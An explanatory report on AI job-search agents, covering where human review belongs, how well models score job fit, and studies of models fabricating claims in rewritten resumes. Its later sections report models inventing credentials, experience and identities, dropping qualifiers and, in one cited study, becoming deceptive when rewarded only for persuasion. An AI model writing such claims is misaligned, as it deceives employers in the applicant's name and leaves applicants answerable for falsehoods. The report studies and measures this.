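# Job Applications by AI Agents: Which Steps Need Human Review, and Where Hiring Can Be Automated

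## What a job-search agent does, and what it means to leave it unreviewed

A job-search agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out steps of a job search for a person. A language model by itself only produces text, such as a draft cover letter, but an agent can also open web pages, type into forms and press buttons. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly defines AI agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. For a job-search agent, that environment is mostly job boards, employers' careers pages and the job seeker's inbox.

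404 Media's *‘I Applied to 2,843 Roles’* (October 2024) describes an early case in which a reporter typed one command and ate breakfast while a bot searched LinkedIn, chose a job, generated a resume, wrote a cover letter and told the company the reporter was authorized to work. Using the bot, the reporter applied for 17 jobs in an hour. Hutchinson's *LinkedIn automates job application process for premium users* (2026) reports that by June 2026 LinkedIn was rolling out its own tool, the Premium Apply Assistant, which fills in applications and drafts introductory letters for paying members to submit.

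An unreviewed submission is an application that an agent sends before the applicant has read it. The usual safeguard is a checkpoint, where the agent stops until a person has read, corrected or approved its work. A checkpoint takes time that the applicant wanted to save, so it matters where in the process it goes.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a payroll clerk wants a better-paid job. The agent first collects openings. Loopcv, a company that sells such software, says on its product page, *AI Job Application Agent*, that its agent scans LinkedIn, Indeed, Glassdoor and more than 30 other job boards every day. The agent then compares each advertisement with the clerk's resume and stated preferences on salary or location, and often gives the opening a fit score, a number or grade for how well it suits the clerk.

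For the openings that pass, the agent rearranges and rewords the resume to emphasize what matches the advertisement, and it drafts a cover letter. This is the first step where the agent can fabricate, that is, state something about the applicant that the applicant's real history does not support. Inventing an employer is fabrication, and so is listing five years of experience with a payroll program that the clerk has used for two.

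The agent then fills in the application form. Simplify's *Use Copilot to autofill applications*, the help page for a browser extension, separates common fields (contact details, education, work authorization) from questions specific to one job, such as why the applicant wants it. The extension fills the common fields from a saved profile. It can reuse an earlier answer to a job-specific question when the exact question comes up again, and Simplify tells users to check those answers for old company names and dates. Some fields are screening questions, whose answers can exclude an applicant outright. Many forms end with an attestation, which the applicant ticks or signs to state that everything in the application is true.

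Once a person or the agent presses Submit, the application arrives in the employer's applicant tracking system, the software that receives, sorts and stores applications. *What really happens after you apply for a job?* (January 2025) describes what happens next, as told by Greenhouse, which makes one such system and has more than 7,500 employers as customers. The application joins a queue, and for 95% of jobs the system sends an automatic thank-you email. Most recruiters work through the queue in order of arrival and see the resume, letter and answers exactly as the applicant sent them. When a job is popular, they may filter the queue, for instance to look at referrals first, and then no one ever reads some of the applications.

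Employers can also set rules that reject or advance an application based on one answer. In Greenhouse's example, the system rejects applicants who answer "no" when asked whether they may legally work in the country. Ashby's *Auto-Reject Applications* explains that its competing system runs such rules when the application is submitted and lets the employer delay the rejection email by a chosen number of business days. The rules are applied literally. Ashby illustrates this with a rule against names containing the letter A, which would reject Aaron but not Bob. Workday, which makes hiring software for large employers, has comparable rules that use the form and its questionnaires to decide whether an application continues. Greenhouse stresses that people write its rules and that its AI does not score or rank applicants, but acknowledges that some companies do use AI for this. The difference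 may not matter much to the payroll clerk, because one wrong tick about a work permit can end the application before anyone has looked at it.

If the application passes screening, the employer writes back with an interview invitation or a question about salary or notice period. CareerBoom's (2026) announcement of an agent that covers the whole sequence describes a private mailbox that keeps recruiters' messages apart from the user's personal email. An agent with permission to send email could also answer these messages, making arrangements for the clerk with a person who may not know that software wrote the reply.

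### Who presses the button

The products on sale can do broadly similar things. They differ in where the software has to stop, and there are three main arrangements.

In the prepare-only arrangement, the agent prepares the application and the person submits it. Simplify says that users of its Copilot extension open an employer's form, choose "Autofill this page", review each page, fix any errors and click the employer's own Submit button. It warns that the notice "Application filled" does not mean the employer has received anything. Simplify also has a separate Autopilot that submits selected applications automatically, so knowing the brand is not enough to tell which arrangement is in use. career-ops, an open-source project that scores openings and drafts resumes, also leaves every submission to the user.

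In the approve-first arrangement, the agent submits an application only after the person approves it. Jobscan's *Auto Apply* finds matching jobs, drafts answers from the user's resume, and holds each application for review. The company promises that the user can edit every field and that nothing goes out without approval. Each application uses one credit. Users get a small monthly allowance and can buy more credits in packs of 5, 10 or 25, at $1.40 to $1.70 per application. The company advertises "a few well-matched roles a day".

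Under standing instructions, a person sets criteria once and the agent applies to every job that meets them. Loopcv claims that its agent finds jobs, tailors the resume, writes the letter, answers screening questions from the resume and past responses, and submits the application without manual clicking. The user can see applications and replies afterwards in a dashboard. An illustration on the product page shows the agent sending 1,247 applications in a week.

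The last two arrangements can differ by a single setting. Aplyr's *Review Queue vs. Fully Automated* describes a switch between a mode that waits for the user to accept or reject each job and one that submits without approval. The app labels the automatic mode "Recommended". Aplyr suggests using the review mode for a few days, then switching once the matches look right. That is a sensible test of whether the agent picks suitable jobs, but a user could be happy with every match without knowing what answers the agent had written.

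A market guide by Jobscan uses other labels: fully automated tools, copilots that leave a person in charge of each submission, and managed services, in which human assistants use AI to help them apply for the client. It lists review in Loopcv as optional, so users may be able to add a checkpoint to that product too. Jobscan estimates that callbacks, meaning positive responses such as interview invitations, follow 1 to 6% of applications for fully automated tools, 5 to 15% for copilots and 40 to 60% for managed services. I would not rely on these numbers, because nobody has audited them, the people who choose each kind of service apply for different jobs, and Jobscan itself sells an approve-first product.

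The switch changes the agent's autonomy, which Feng and colleagues define as how far its designers intend it to run without its user. They treat autonomy as a choice separate from the agent's abilities, and they define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent to something consequential. An observer can read the logs and shut the agent off in an emergency. Approve-first products fit the approver's role fairly well, though Jobscan also lets the user edit fields. Users who leave standing instructions are close to observers. Such scales predate language models, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work.

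The arrangement determines whether a person has the chance to read an application, but it cannot make them read it. Aplyr's *Managing Your Autopilot Queue* describes a "Select all" box that lets a user accept every waiting application at once. If the user does this without opening the applications, they are unreviewed submissions by the definition above. A person can also click Submit without scrolling through a form that Simplify has filled in. Feng and colleagues raise the same worry about approvers in general, that a disengaged user will end up rubber-stamping.

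### Four questions to ask of a step

Nobody has to choose one arrangement for the whole search. The payroll clerk could let the agent look for openings all night and still insist on reading every form. Four questions help in deciding, step by step:

1. Can the act be undone?
2. Would anyone notice an error?
3. Who bears the cost of an error?
4. Does the act state something in the applicant's name?

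A submitted job application can be hard to withdraw. Jooble, a job board, sends the resume and contact details to the employer as soon as the user clicks to apply, and offers no way to cancel. The State of Tennessee's *How do I withdraw my application* says that applicants for state jobs can neither withdraw nor edit a submitted application. Indeed's *My Jobs* says that people can withdraw only if they applied directly on Indeed, and warns that they may be unable to apply again and that the employer may still contact them. Handshake's *General requirements for withdrawing an application* explains that only the employer can remove an application made on the student job site if it went through Greenhouse. Withdrawing an application also does little to correct a false statement that a recruiter has already read.

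How easily an error can be noticed doesn't depend on whether it can be reversed, and some reversible errors stay hidden for months. A thank-you email confirms that an application arrived, but its contents may still be wrong. Greenhouse reports that for more than half of jobs, applicants get an email after an automatic rejection, and that applicants whom a recruiter has filtered out may hear nothing. So if the agent gives the wrong answer about the clerk's work permit, the clerk gets a form rejection or silence, the same response the clerk might get because many people applied. Hutchinson writes that LinkedIn's assistant attaches a confidence indicator to each part of an application to show whether it is ready. This can help a little, but the indicator reflects LinkedIn's assessment, and the clerk is the one who knows whether the correct answer is two years or five.

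An error may harm the applicant, who loses a chance at a job or gives a home address to a fraudulent advertiser. It may also harm a recruiter who reads an application from someone who doesn't want the job, or the next person in the queue. High application volumes multiply these harms. People may reasonably take risks with their own time, but they have less right to take them with other people's. The agent's seller loses rather little from an error. Aplyr refunds the credit when a submission fails, but a submission that goes through uses up a credit whether or not its answers are correct.

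An agent makes claims about the applicant when it writes a cover letter or answers a question about work authorization, but not when it searches a job board. The employer takes these claims as the applicant's own words. Hutchinson quotes LinkedIn's assurance that recruiters are not shown the AI's part in the draft, so the employer has no cue to read the claims differently.

The consequences of leaving a step unreviewed can differ greatly between the start and the end of the process. When the agent saves an unsuitable listing, the clerk can easily see it in the list and delete it in perhaps a minute, and no employer learns of it. If the agent saves forty unsuitable jobs, the clerk spends an annoying evening deleting them.

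Ticking the attestation also takes a single click and is no harder for the software. Once the application has been sent, though, the clerk may be unable to withdraw the tick. If the attestation is false, nothing in the confirmation email will reveal it. An employer who relies on it may interview or hire on a wrong basis, and the clerk may have to answer for that. The attestation covers the whole application, so it depends on every earlier step. If the resume says five years when the truth is two, the attestation is false even if the agent filled in the rest of the form perfectly. Even if every line is true, a clerk who has not read the application is giving an assurance about a document they have never seen. This raises a question about responsibility, and people disagree about whether a general instruction given weeks earlier is enough to support that assurance.

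### The employer's version

Employers face the same choice, often with software from the same companies. Indeed has announced one agent for job seekers, Career Scout, and another for employers, Talent Scout. LinkedIn announced the second generation of its Hiring Assistant for recruiters in October 2026. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) sort what such a system may do into four permissions: observe, recommend, prepare an action for approval, and execute it. Like Feng and colleagues, they separate what a system is allowed to do from what it is able to do. They also record separately who makes the employment decision, because software might contact or interview a candidate while a person still decides whom to hire. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that a machine can safely make the final decision. They chose those works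 to trace the field's development, not to cover all the research, but anyone who wants to remove the person still has to show that it is safe.

An automatic rejection rule is also a standing instruction, and a much older form of automation than agents. An agent can submit an application and a rule can reject it without any review by the applicant or a recruiter. The same four questions apply to these rules, though the harms fall in different places. Ashby lets recruiters search the archive for candidates rejected by a rule and cancel rejection emails that haven't been sent, so the employer can often reverse the rejection. But someone has to think to look, and a candidate rejected by a badly written rule is in no position to ask them to.

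## Finding openings and judging fit

Before it starts an application, a job-search agent may miss a suitable listing or score it too low. The payroll clerk can recover fairly easily from a missed listing, which will probably still be online the next day and may appear on other sites. A low score is harder to recover from, because the clerk may never learn that the job existed, and an agent that records the links it has processed won't look at that job again.

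### Collecting the listings

The simplest way for an agent to collect listings is through an API, which lets one program request data from another. career-ops, the open-source project that leaves every submission to its user, mostly works this way. It requests openings from Greenhouse, Ashby and Lever, which host employers' job listings. Its creator, Santiago Fernández de Valderrama Aparicio, notes in *Why career-ops* that these requests cost nothing and use no language model. If a careers page has no API, the agent opens it in an automated browser.

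The program does not scrape listings from LinkedIn's pages because, Fernández de Valderrama says, LinkedIn's terms prohibit it, and disguising the program as an ordinary visitor would put users' accounts at risk and start an arms race. He adds that the public APIs cover most high-quality engineering jobs. That may be true of software companies, but a local builder hiring a payroll clerk may use none of these systems. Users can still paste in a job-alert email from LinkedIn, and the agent will read its listings.

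Fernández de Valderrama warns that some companies leave closed jobs in their public feeds, and that career-ops treats every job in a feed as open unless the user turns on an extra check. The check opens each new listing and looks for a working Apply button, phrases such as "applications closed", and a posting date that is too old for that type of job. An earlier version misjudged some jobs that were several months old. An undetected stale listing wastes a few minutes if the clerk opens it, and rather more if the agent has already tailored a resume to it.

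None of this needs a person's approval, because the agent is only reading public pages.

### Turning a listing into a score

The simplest way to score fit is to give a language model the resume and the job advertisement and ask for a number. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses such a prompt with a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 means the resume meets some of the key requirements. To score jobs from the applicant's side, it uses a similar prompt with the words for the person and the job swapped.

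An employer wants to know whether an applicant can do the job, while the applicant also wants to know whether the job is worth having. Zhao and Wei call these two questions qualification and preference, and they warn that putting several such judgments under one "AI match score" makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell.

career-ops tries to cover both. Fernández de Valderrama sets out the method in *How career-ops scores job listings*. The model gives each job a score from 1.0 to 5.0, using six dimensions:

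| Dimension | What the model considers |
|---|---|
| Match | How the job's requirements compare with specific lines of the resume |
| North-star alignment | How close the job is to the kinds of role the user wants |
| Compensation | How the salary compares with the market, from a web search |
| Cultural signals | Company culture, stability, growth stage and remote-work policy |
| Red flags | Obstacles and warning signs, which can only lower the score |
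| Global | Overall fit, which decides the recommendation |

The agent recommends applying for jobs that score 4.0 or higher, and applying at once if the score is at least 4.5. It advises applying for jobs that score between 3.5 and 3.9 only if there is a specific reason, and advises against applying for any that score below 3.5. The user can override any of these recommendations.

In the six-dimension version, the model weighs the dimensions itself instead of using a formula. An earlier version, described in *I Built a Multi-Agent Job Search System with Claude Code*, had ten dimensions with fixed weights, and a poor score on role match or skills lowered the total regardless of the other scores. Fernández de Valderrama argues that fixed weights would suit some employers and users badly, but acknowledges that two models may score the same job differently. Users can't check the total by arithmetic,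 but each score is listed with the resume lines and job requirements behind it. That helps only if they open the report, and they have less reason to open reports on jobs the agent recommends skipping.

Fernández de Valderrama says adding automatic submission to career-ops would take two days, but he refuses to do it because he thinks recruiters are right to complain about mass applications written by AI. The script that prepares forms contains no command to submit them. But when the model operates a browser, the ban on submitting relies partly on a written instruction, and the project's disclaimer warns that models can behave unpredictably.

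### What one search with career-ops shows

*What 740 listings taught me about the AI-era job market* describes Fernández de Valderrama's own job search between January and April 2026. His AI agent evaluated 740 listings, he applied for 68 jobs, and he accepted one offer, as head of applied AI at Zinkee. About 35% of the listings were for the wrong kind of role, 18% were at the wrong level, 16% paid below the market and 12% had warning signs in the text. Another 10% or so were reasonable jobs that did not quite suit him.

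His accounts differ slightly on the number of applications. The README also gives 68 and adds 12 interviews, but his biography on the career-ops site and his comment on Product Hunt's *Career-Ops on Claude* give 66. The accounts differ more on how much the agent filtered out. The article on 740 listings treats the 91% he did not apply for as having failed the cut-off. In the earlier account of 631 evaluations, 74% scored below 4.0, which would leave about 164 at or above it, and he sent 68 applications. If the earlier figure is right, he turned down more than half of the jobs the agent recommended and did much of the filtering through his own reading.

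The job he took may not have come through the filter. In his Product Hunt comment, he says it "came inbound" after a chief executive noticed his work and approached him. He calls building the tool "the ultimate proof of competence", but few payroll clerks could get a job that way. According to the README, he left the job six months later to work on career-ops.

He tested the cut-off once, informally, by applying to a small batch of jobs that scored between 3.5 and 3.9. Employers responded much less often, and he concluded that 4.0 was about right, but he published no numbers. Employers' responses also measure only their interest in him, and give little evidence of whether he would have liked the jobs.

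The search shows that one person can run this whole process and get interviews, but not whether the scores helped, because it wasn't compared with a similar search done by hand. Fernández de Valderrama says it was "not a controlled experiment". A command in career-ops now compares a user's scores with the outcomes of their applications. It will be better at revealing scores that were too high than scores that were too low, since most low-scoring jobs never get an application and so have no outcome to compare.

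### What a cut-off does to 1,000 listings

Suppose the clerk's agent collects 1,000 listings, of which 50 fit. It catches 90% of the suitable jobs and wrongly passes only 10% of the rest, so it flags 45 suitable jobs and 95 unsuitable ones. About two-thirds of its 140 recommendations are wrong because far more of the listings were unsuitable than suitable.

At two minutes each, reading the 140 takes the clerk 4 hours and 40 minutes, compared with more than 33 hours for the full thousand. Assuming the clerk judges them correctly, 45 applications go out. If the agent submits all 140 instead, 95 employers receive an application, including the clerk's statements, for a job that doesn't suit the clerk.

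A clerk who reads only the 140 flagged listings will still miss the five suitable jobs the agent rejected. Those five are among the other 860 listings, and reading 100 of those at random would give slightly less than an even chance of finding even one. Lowering the agent's cut-off works better. Suppose a more lenient agent flags 48 of the 50 suitable jobs but also 20% of the unsuitable ones. It flags 238 listings in total, so the clerk reads for about three more hours and gains three suitable jobs. That may be worthwhile if someone reviews the results, but if the agent applies to everything it flags, the same change doubles the unsuitable applications from 95 to 190. The right cut-off therefore depends on whether a person will review the flagged listings before the agent applies.

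It also depends on how choosy the person is. If only 10 of the 1,000 jobs fit, the original agent flags 9 that fit and 99 that don't, so 92% of its recommendations are unsuitable.

### How well models match people to jobs

The agent in this example may be unrealistically accurate. *EHR-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could tell if a resume fitted a job advertisement, with both written in Chinese. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fitting pairs a model accepts and the share of non-fitting pairs it rejects. Guessing scores 50, and the agent in the example would score 90.

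The models scored between 84 and 95 on 486 pairs that experts had labelled for the benchmark, but between 52 and 57 on 900 pairs from real recruitment records. An agent that scored 57, with the same error rate on suitable and unsuitable jobs, would identify about 29 of the clerk's 50 suitable jobs and wrongly accept about 409 unsuitable ones.

That conclusion is probably too pessimistic. The positive labels in the real records came from hiring staff who were satisfied with a candidate, but 207 of the negative labels were for jobs that someone had viewed and not applied for. People skip jobs they could do well, usually for reasons their resumes don't show. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. Even so, a simple statistical model trained only on the advertisements reached about 63. The records evidently contained patterns that could not have been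 inferred from one resume and one advertisement.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well models rank a list of jobs for one person, which is closer to a job-search agent's task. On constructed examples, the best models scored about 97 out of 100, but plain word-matching scored 89, so the examples were rather easy. On a company's private records of which recommended jobs people applied for, the best of five models scored 63, slightly below the company's own system at 66.

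Other tests on real data also show modest results. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes LinkedIn's system, which learns from the jobs that members apply for, skip or dismiss. Training raised a language model's AUC from 0.69 to 0.74. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

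In *ConFit v3*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to reorder the 20 resumes that an older matching system had ranked highest for a job. On one dataset, GPT-5 raised the ranking score from 52 to 57, and a much smaller model trained on recruitment data reached 61. On another dataset, GPT-5 lowered the score from 80 to 75. Newer models may do better, but part of the problem is in the hiring records, where Yu and colleagues found resumes that looked stronger than the one the employer had accepted, probably because those people had never applied.

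*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports a much higher figure. Recruiters agreed with 888 of 927 values from a system that scores skills, seniority and other dimensions separately. This may overstate the system's accuracy, because the recruiters were not blinded and people who can see a machine's answer tend to accept it. Separate values do make it easier to find which judgment was wrong. Expert judgment is also an imperfect standard. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), researchers added a qualification to a resume or removed one, then asked experts which version was stronger. In 15 sets of answers, the correlation between the experts' preferences and the intended order was only 0.56.

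A model's scores can also depend on the order of the items it compares. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (Du and Liu, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which a model was more likely to choose a suitable item near the start of a list than the same item at the end. An agent that compares forty listings at once could have this problem. Repeating the comparison several times with the listings in different orders reduces it but uses more compute.

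### What the score cannot know

An agent may underestimate an applicant's fit for a job if it reads only their current resume. Abhinav (2026), in *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking*, tested a tool on one person's history and nine advertisements. When the tool could also read older resumes, the fit score for a senior data analyst job rose from 59 to 82, because the current resume had left out relevant early work. The scores for two specialised scientific jobs fell by 8 points each, because the tool added experience that only looked related. The trial was small and used the tool's own scoring system, but a 23-point increase could easily lift a job above a cut-off.

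Some job advertisements are ghost jobs, meaning that the company isn't actively trying to fill the position. Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake “Ghost Jobs”* (2026) reports Greenhouse's estimate that these made up about 19% of online job advertisements in the second quarter of 2026. Quartz explains that Greenhouse counts advertisements that led to no hiring activity. An earlier analysis put the share at 38% in construction. If the 19% rate applied to the clerk's 45 suitable jobs, eight or nine would be ghost jobs.

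The text of an advertisement seldom shows that a job is a ghost job. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) points out that even a listing that stays up for months is weak evidence, since the employer can say that it is struggling to find good candidates. Posting another advertisement costs employers almost nothing. career-ops looks for reposted listings and rates how legitimate each one seems, separately from the fit score, but it presents these ratings as observations, not verdicts. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, distinguishes ghost jobs from scams that use fake listings to steal identities or spread malware. A ghost job wastes an application, but a scammer can use the home address and work history in it to do lasting harm. A high fit score doesn't protect against scams, because a scammer can write an advertisement that fits the clerk perfectly.

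An agent might also apply to the clerk's present employer by accident. The clerk can tell it to block the company's name, but recruitment agencies often advertise without naming their client. A payroll job in the same town, with the same software and a slightly higher salary, may be the clerk's own job or a colleague's. The clerk might recognise it in seconds from those details, while an agent could give it an excellent score because of them. Once the agent has submitted the application, the clerk can't make the employer forget it.

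Preferences are even harder to delegate. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, and they describe users as weighing decision quality against effort saved. Fernández de Valderrama spent thirty minutes defining his target roles and later thought he should have spent two hours, because his vague definitions produced weeks of irrelevant results.

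More time won't help with a preference that the clerk doesn't have yet. Du and Liu cite research finding that the ideal jobs people describe differ considerably from the jobs they apply for. The clerk may ask for a higher salary, then see a school's advertisement for term-time work and realise that free summers matter more. If the instructions had set a minimum salary, the agent would have removed that advertisement before the clerk saw it. Showing the advertisement with a low fit score may also discourage people. OPM, the US government's personnel office, notes that applicants who are told they fit a job poorly are more likely to withdraw, and that research on using fit measures to screen people out is "still in its infancy".

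To guard against this, the clerk can use career-ops to group the 860 rejected listings by reason instead of reading them all. Fernández de Valderrama used this feature twice and wishes he had used it every week. If the salary rule alone removed 160 jobs, the clerk can open a few of them and decide whether the rule is right.

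## Writing the resume and the answers: invented claims and what review catches

For each job that passes the filter, the agent rewrites the clerk's resume and drafts answers to the application questions. Suppose the advertisement asks for advanced Excel, two years of running payroll in Workday and a payroll qualification. The clerk's resume lists "basic Excel", a different payroll program and no qualification. A language model will often fill these gaps with invented claims that read as smoothly as the true parts, where a good careers adviser would leave the gaps or ask the clerk about them.

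### Why a model adds claims

Much of this comes from the task, which gives the model two documents and an instruction to make one match the other. The advertisement contains claims that would improve the resume, already in the employer's words, and nothing in the instruction marks them as untrue of this applicant. If matching is the only goal, adding "Workday" is as good an edit as changing "did the payroll" to "managed the payroll". The two documents also don't show whether the clerk lacks a qualification or just forgot to list it.

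Training probably makes models more likely to invent claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns no points.

A resume also has to persuade. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for how far it shifts beliefs substantially increases misaligned behavior, and that fabrication can come from deception or from plain error. Better guidance and rewards improved both honesty and persuasiveness. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to promote certain books embellished those books 43 percentage points more often than others, but outright invention rose by only 3 points. The differences almost vanished when the models weren't told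 to persuade.

AI models may be most likely to invent claims when the candidate fits the job poorly. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs. Almost every model used more elaborate language for moderately suited candidates than for well-suited ones. The models were told not to fabricate credentials, and nobody checked whether they did, so this is evidence only about style.

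### What fabrication looks like

*Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) and *Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) both classify the false claims that models put into resumes. The table below draws on both papers. Its software examples come from *Grounded Optimization*, and its payroll examples are hypothetical.

| Kind | The applicant's history | The rewritten resume |
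|---|---|---|
| Invented credential | No payroll qualification | "Certified payroll professional" |
| Dropped qualifier | "Basic Excel" | "Excel" |
| Inflated scope | Helped to prepare one department's payroll | "Led payroll for the company" |
| Invented result | A software job with no performance figures | "Reduced API latency by 90%" |
| Technology that did not yet exist | A software job in 2018 | Work with LangChain, a programming toolkit released in late 2022 |
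| Experience moved between fields | Data work on Amazon's cloud services | Similar work on Microsoft's cloud services |

Some of these are much easier to spot than others. Anyone who looks up LangChain's release date can tell that the 2018 job is wrong. The dropped "basic" is harder to catch because it leaves no false word on the page, so a reader has to notice that the word is missing.

Indukuri and Agrawal also describe how a model may remove true statements, condensing eight bullet points into four or five and folding the applicant's most distinctive achievements into a bland summary. This seems to be less common. Their software checked for jobs that had lost more than one bullet point and found none in the drafts that models wrote without safeguards.

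### An experiment with 180 rewrites

Takano measured how often models fabricate and what reduces fabrication. The experiment used ten synthetic resumes and twenty job advertisements, two for each resume. Each resume met about 75% of the requirements in one of its advertisements and about 45% in the other. Every advertisement also contained a trap, a plausible requirement that the resume did not meet. For each resume, Takano listed the facts it contained and some plausible things it lacked, such as certificates, tools and languages.

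Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each resume for both advertisements, three times under each of three conditions, which makes 180 runs:

- **Automated:** the model received an ordinary prompt that neither encouraged invention nor forbade it.
- **Guardrail:** the prompt also contained strict rules against adding unsupported facts, upgrading qualifiers, reinterpreting experience as another field, and papering over gaps. A written instruction of this kind is called a prompt guardrail.
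- **Human review:** the model received the ordinary prompt without the rules, and a person then corrected each draft against the list of facts.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from a different company, counted the unsupported claims, because models tend to favor their own output. Takano also ran a newer model, Claude Fable 5, once on each of the twenty pairs, with the ordinary prompt and no review.

| Drafts | With at least one fabrication | Fabrications per draft | With an invented identity |
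|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 96.7% | 6.80 | 6 of 60 |
| Guardrail | 50.0% | 0.92 | 0 of 60 |
| After human review | 75.0% | 2.82 | 0 of 60 |
| Newer model, automated | 90.0% | 4.65 | 0 of 20 |

The 96.7% figure counts a slightly inflated phrase the same as an invented certificate, so it doesn't show that nearly every resume contained a lie that could get someone fired. It also depends on the judging model, which matched Takano's hand check on 18 of 20 drafts. The disagreements were over embellishments, which people could reasonably judge differently. Still, an average of 6.80 flagged claims per draft is far too many for borderline cases alone to account for.

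Completely new claims made up 58% of the fabrications in the automated drafts, well ahead of exaggerations of true ones. In the book promotions, by contrast, exaggeration was much more common than invention. One likely reason is that a job advertisement lists specific things for the model to add.

The automated drafts also scored highest for how well they matched the advertisement, at 4.88 out of 5 against 4.55 with the guardrail, but some of that match came from invented claims. An applicant who compared the two versions without checking the facts might well prefer the one with more false claims.

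The newer model no longer invented identities, and it claimed to meet only about 10% of the trap requirements, compared with 47% for the older model in the drafts awaiting review. But it still added plausible invented claims to most resumes. With only 20 drafts, the true share containing such claims could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so the experiment can't show whether the newer model fabricates in fewer drafts than the older one. The newer model, though better, did worse without safeguards than the older model did with a guardrail.

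A model may change a person's role or scope more often when that person has changed careers. Four of the resumes combined two specialties. Takano counted these changes across 12 unreviewed drafts of each resume, and the count rose as the specialties grew further apart: 12 for a designer who also did web development, 13 for a recruiter with marketing experience, 23 for a graphic designer who had managed IT programs, and 36 for a German lawyer who had moved into localization, the adaptation of products for other countries. In the lawyer's case, the model rewrote legal practice as leadership of localization programs. There was only one resume at each distance, so the trend could be a coincidence, but it makes sense because a model has more opportunities to blend two careers when the advertisement asks for only one of them.

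### Why the guardrail did better on counts

The guardrail acts while the model is writing, so most false claims never reach the page. The reviewer started with drafts that averaged 6.88 fabrications and had to find them among true sentences in the same style. Review removed 59% of the fabrications overall but left at least one in 75% of the drafts, because a draft is clean only when every fabrication is gone. Someone who catches each fabrication with a probability of 59% would remove all seven from a draft only about 2% of the time. Takano's reviewer cleared 14 of the 58 drafts that needed it, presumably because some contained only a few fabrications.

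How much the reviewer caught depended on the kind of fabrication:

| Kind | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item on the list of things the applicant lacked | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered claim | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifier | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| Other new claim | 244 | 111 | 55% |

The invented identities were names and contact details, which Takano had left out of the synthetic resumes for privacy, so a stranger's name at the top of the page was hard to miss. A new line about reconciling accounts looks like the lines around it, and roughly half of such additions survived review. Review also cut the share of drafts that claimed a trap requirement from 47% to 2%, compared with 5% under the guardrail, probably because the last step of the review was to go through the advertisement's requirements one by one.

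The evidence is thin for Takano's conclusion that a human checkpoint provides near-categorical guarantees against the worst fabrications. A reviewer who missed a quarter of invented identities would still catch six in a row about 18% of the time. The guardrail drafts contained no invented identities either, so the reviewer only equalled the guardrail there. The trap result is one draft in 57 after review against three in 57 with the guardrail. The difference between 50.0% and 75.0% is also uncertain, since one that large could easily arise by chance with only 20 pairs of resume and advertisement (p = 0.21).

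Nobody has yet tested a guardrail followed by human review. If the reviewer removed the same share of fabrications from guardrail drafts, about 0.4 would remain in each. The payroll clerk's 45 applications would then contain about 18 unsupported claims, compared with 41 under the guardrail alone and just over 300 with neither safeguard. This estimate may be too optimistic, because the fabrications that get past a guardrail are mostly plausible additions, which the reviewer caught only about half the time, and people may read less carefully when errors are rare.

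All the review results also come from one reviewer, Takano, who had designed the experiment and knew what kinds of fabrication to expect. Takano followed a fixed order of checks and limited each session to about two and a half hours. Even so, one draft mistakenly went through unedited, and one review added a fabrication to a draft that had none. An applicant who is tired and has many resumes to review will probably make more mistakes.

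### What software can check

Ordinary software can catch some fabrications by checking drafts against fixed rules. Indukuri and Agrawal used five safeguards. The prompt includes a timeline of which technologies existed during each job, and rules against changing employers, education and other fixed facts. After the model writes a draft, a program compares each job with the original, using a list of 257 cloud services and similar products, and restores the old text if a new provider has appeared. Another program counts jobs and bullet points to catch deletions. Finally, a second model can reject the draft and ask for another.

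They tested this on 25 synthetic resumes from 14 industries, with five advertisements they wrote to provoke fabrication. The models were GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, all small and old by late-2026 standards. Without defenses, the models produced between 2.48 and 5.36 detected fabrications per resume. With all five layers of defense, they produced between 0.04 and 0.24.

Much of that drop is weak evidence that the defense works. Between 79% and 89% of the fabrications in drafts written without the defense were references to the wrong cloud provider, and the defense removed these references with the same code that the experiment used to count them. The code could count only the false references it recognized, and the defense had already removed those. The count of these references therefore had to be zero however well the defense worked, as Indukuri and Agrawal acknowledge.

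Their results for technologies that did not yet exist are better evidence, because a separate detector counted them. At the lowest temperature tested, where a model's choice of words is most predictable, the defenses cut the count from 7 to 1 for GPT-4.1-nano, from 20 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and from 19 to 1 for Llama. The defenses worked less well at higher temperatures. At the highest tested, GPT-4.1-nano's count fell only from 8 to 4.

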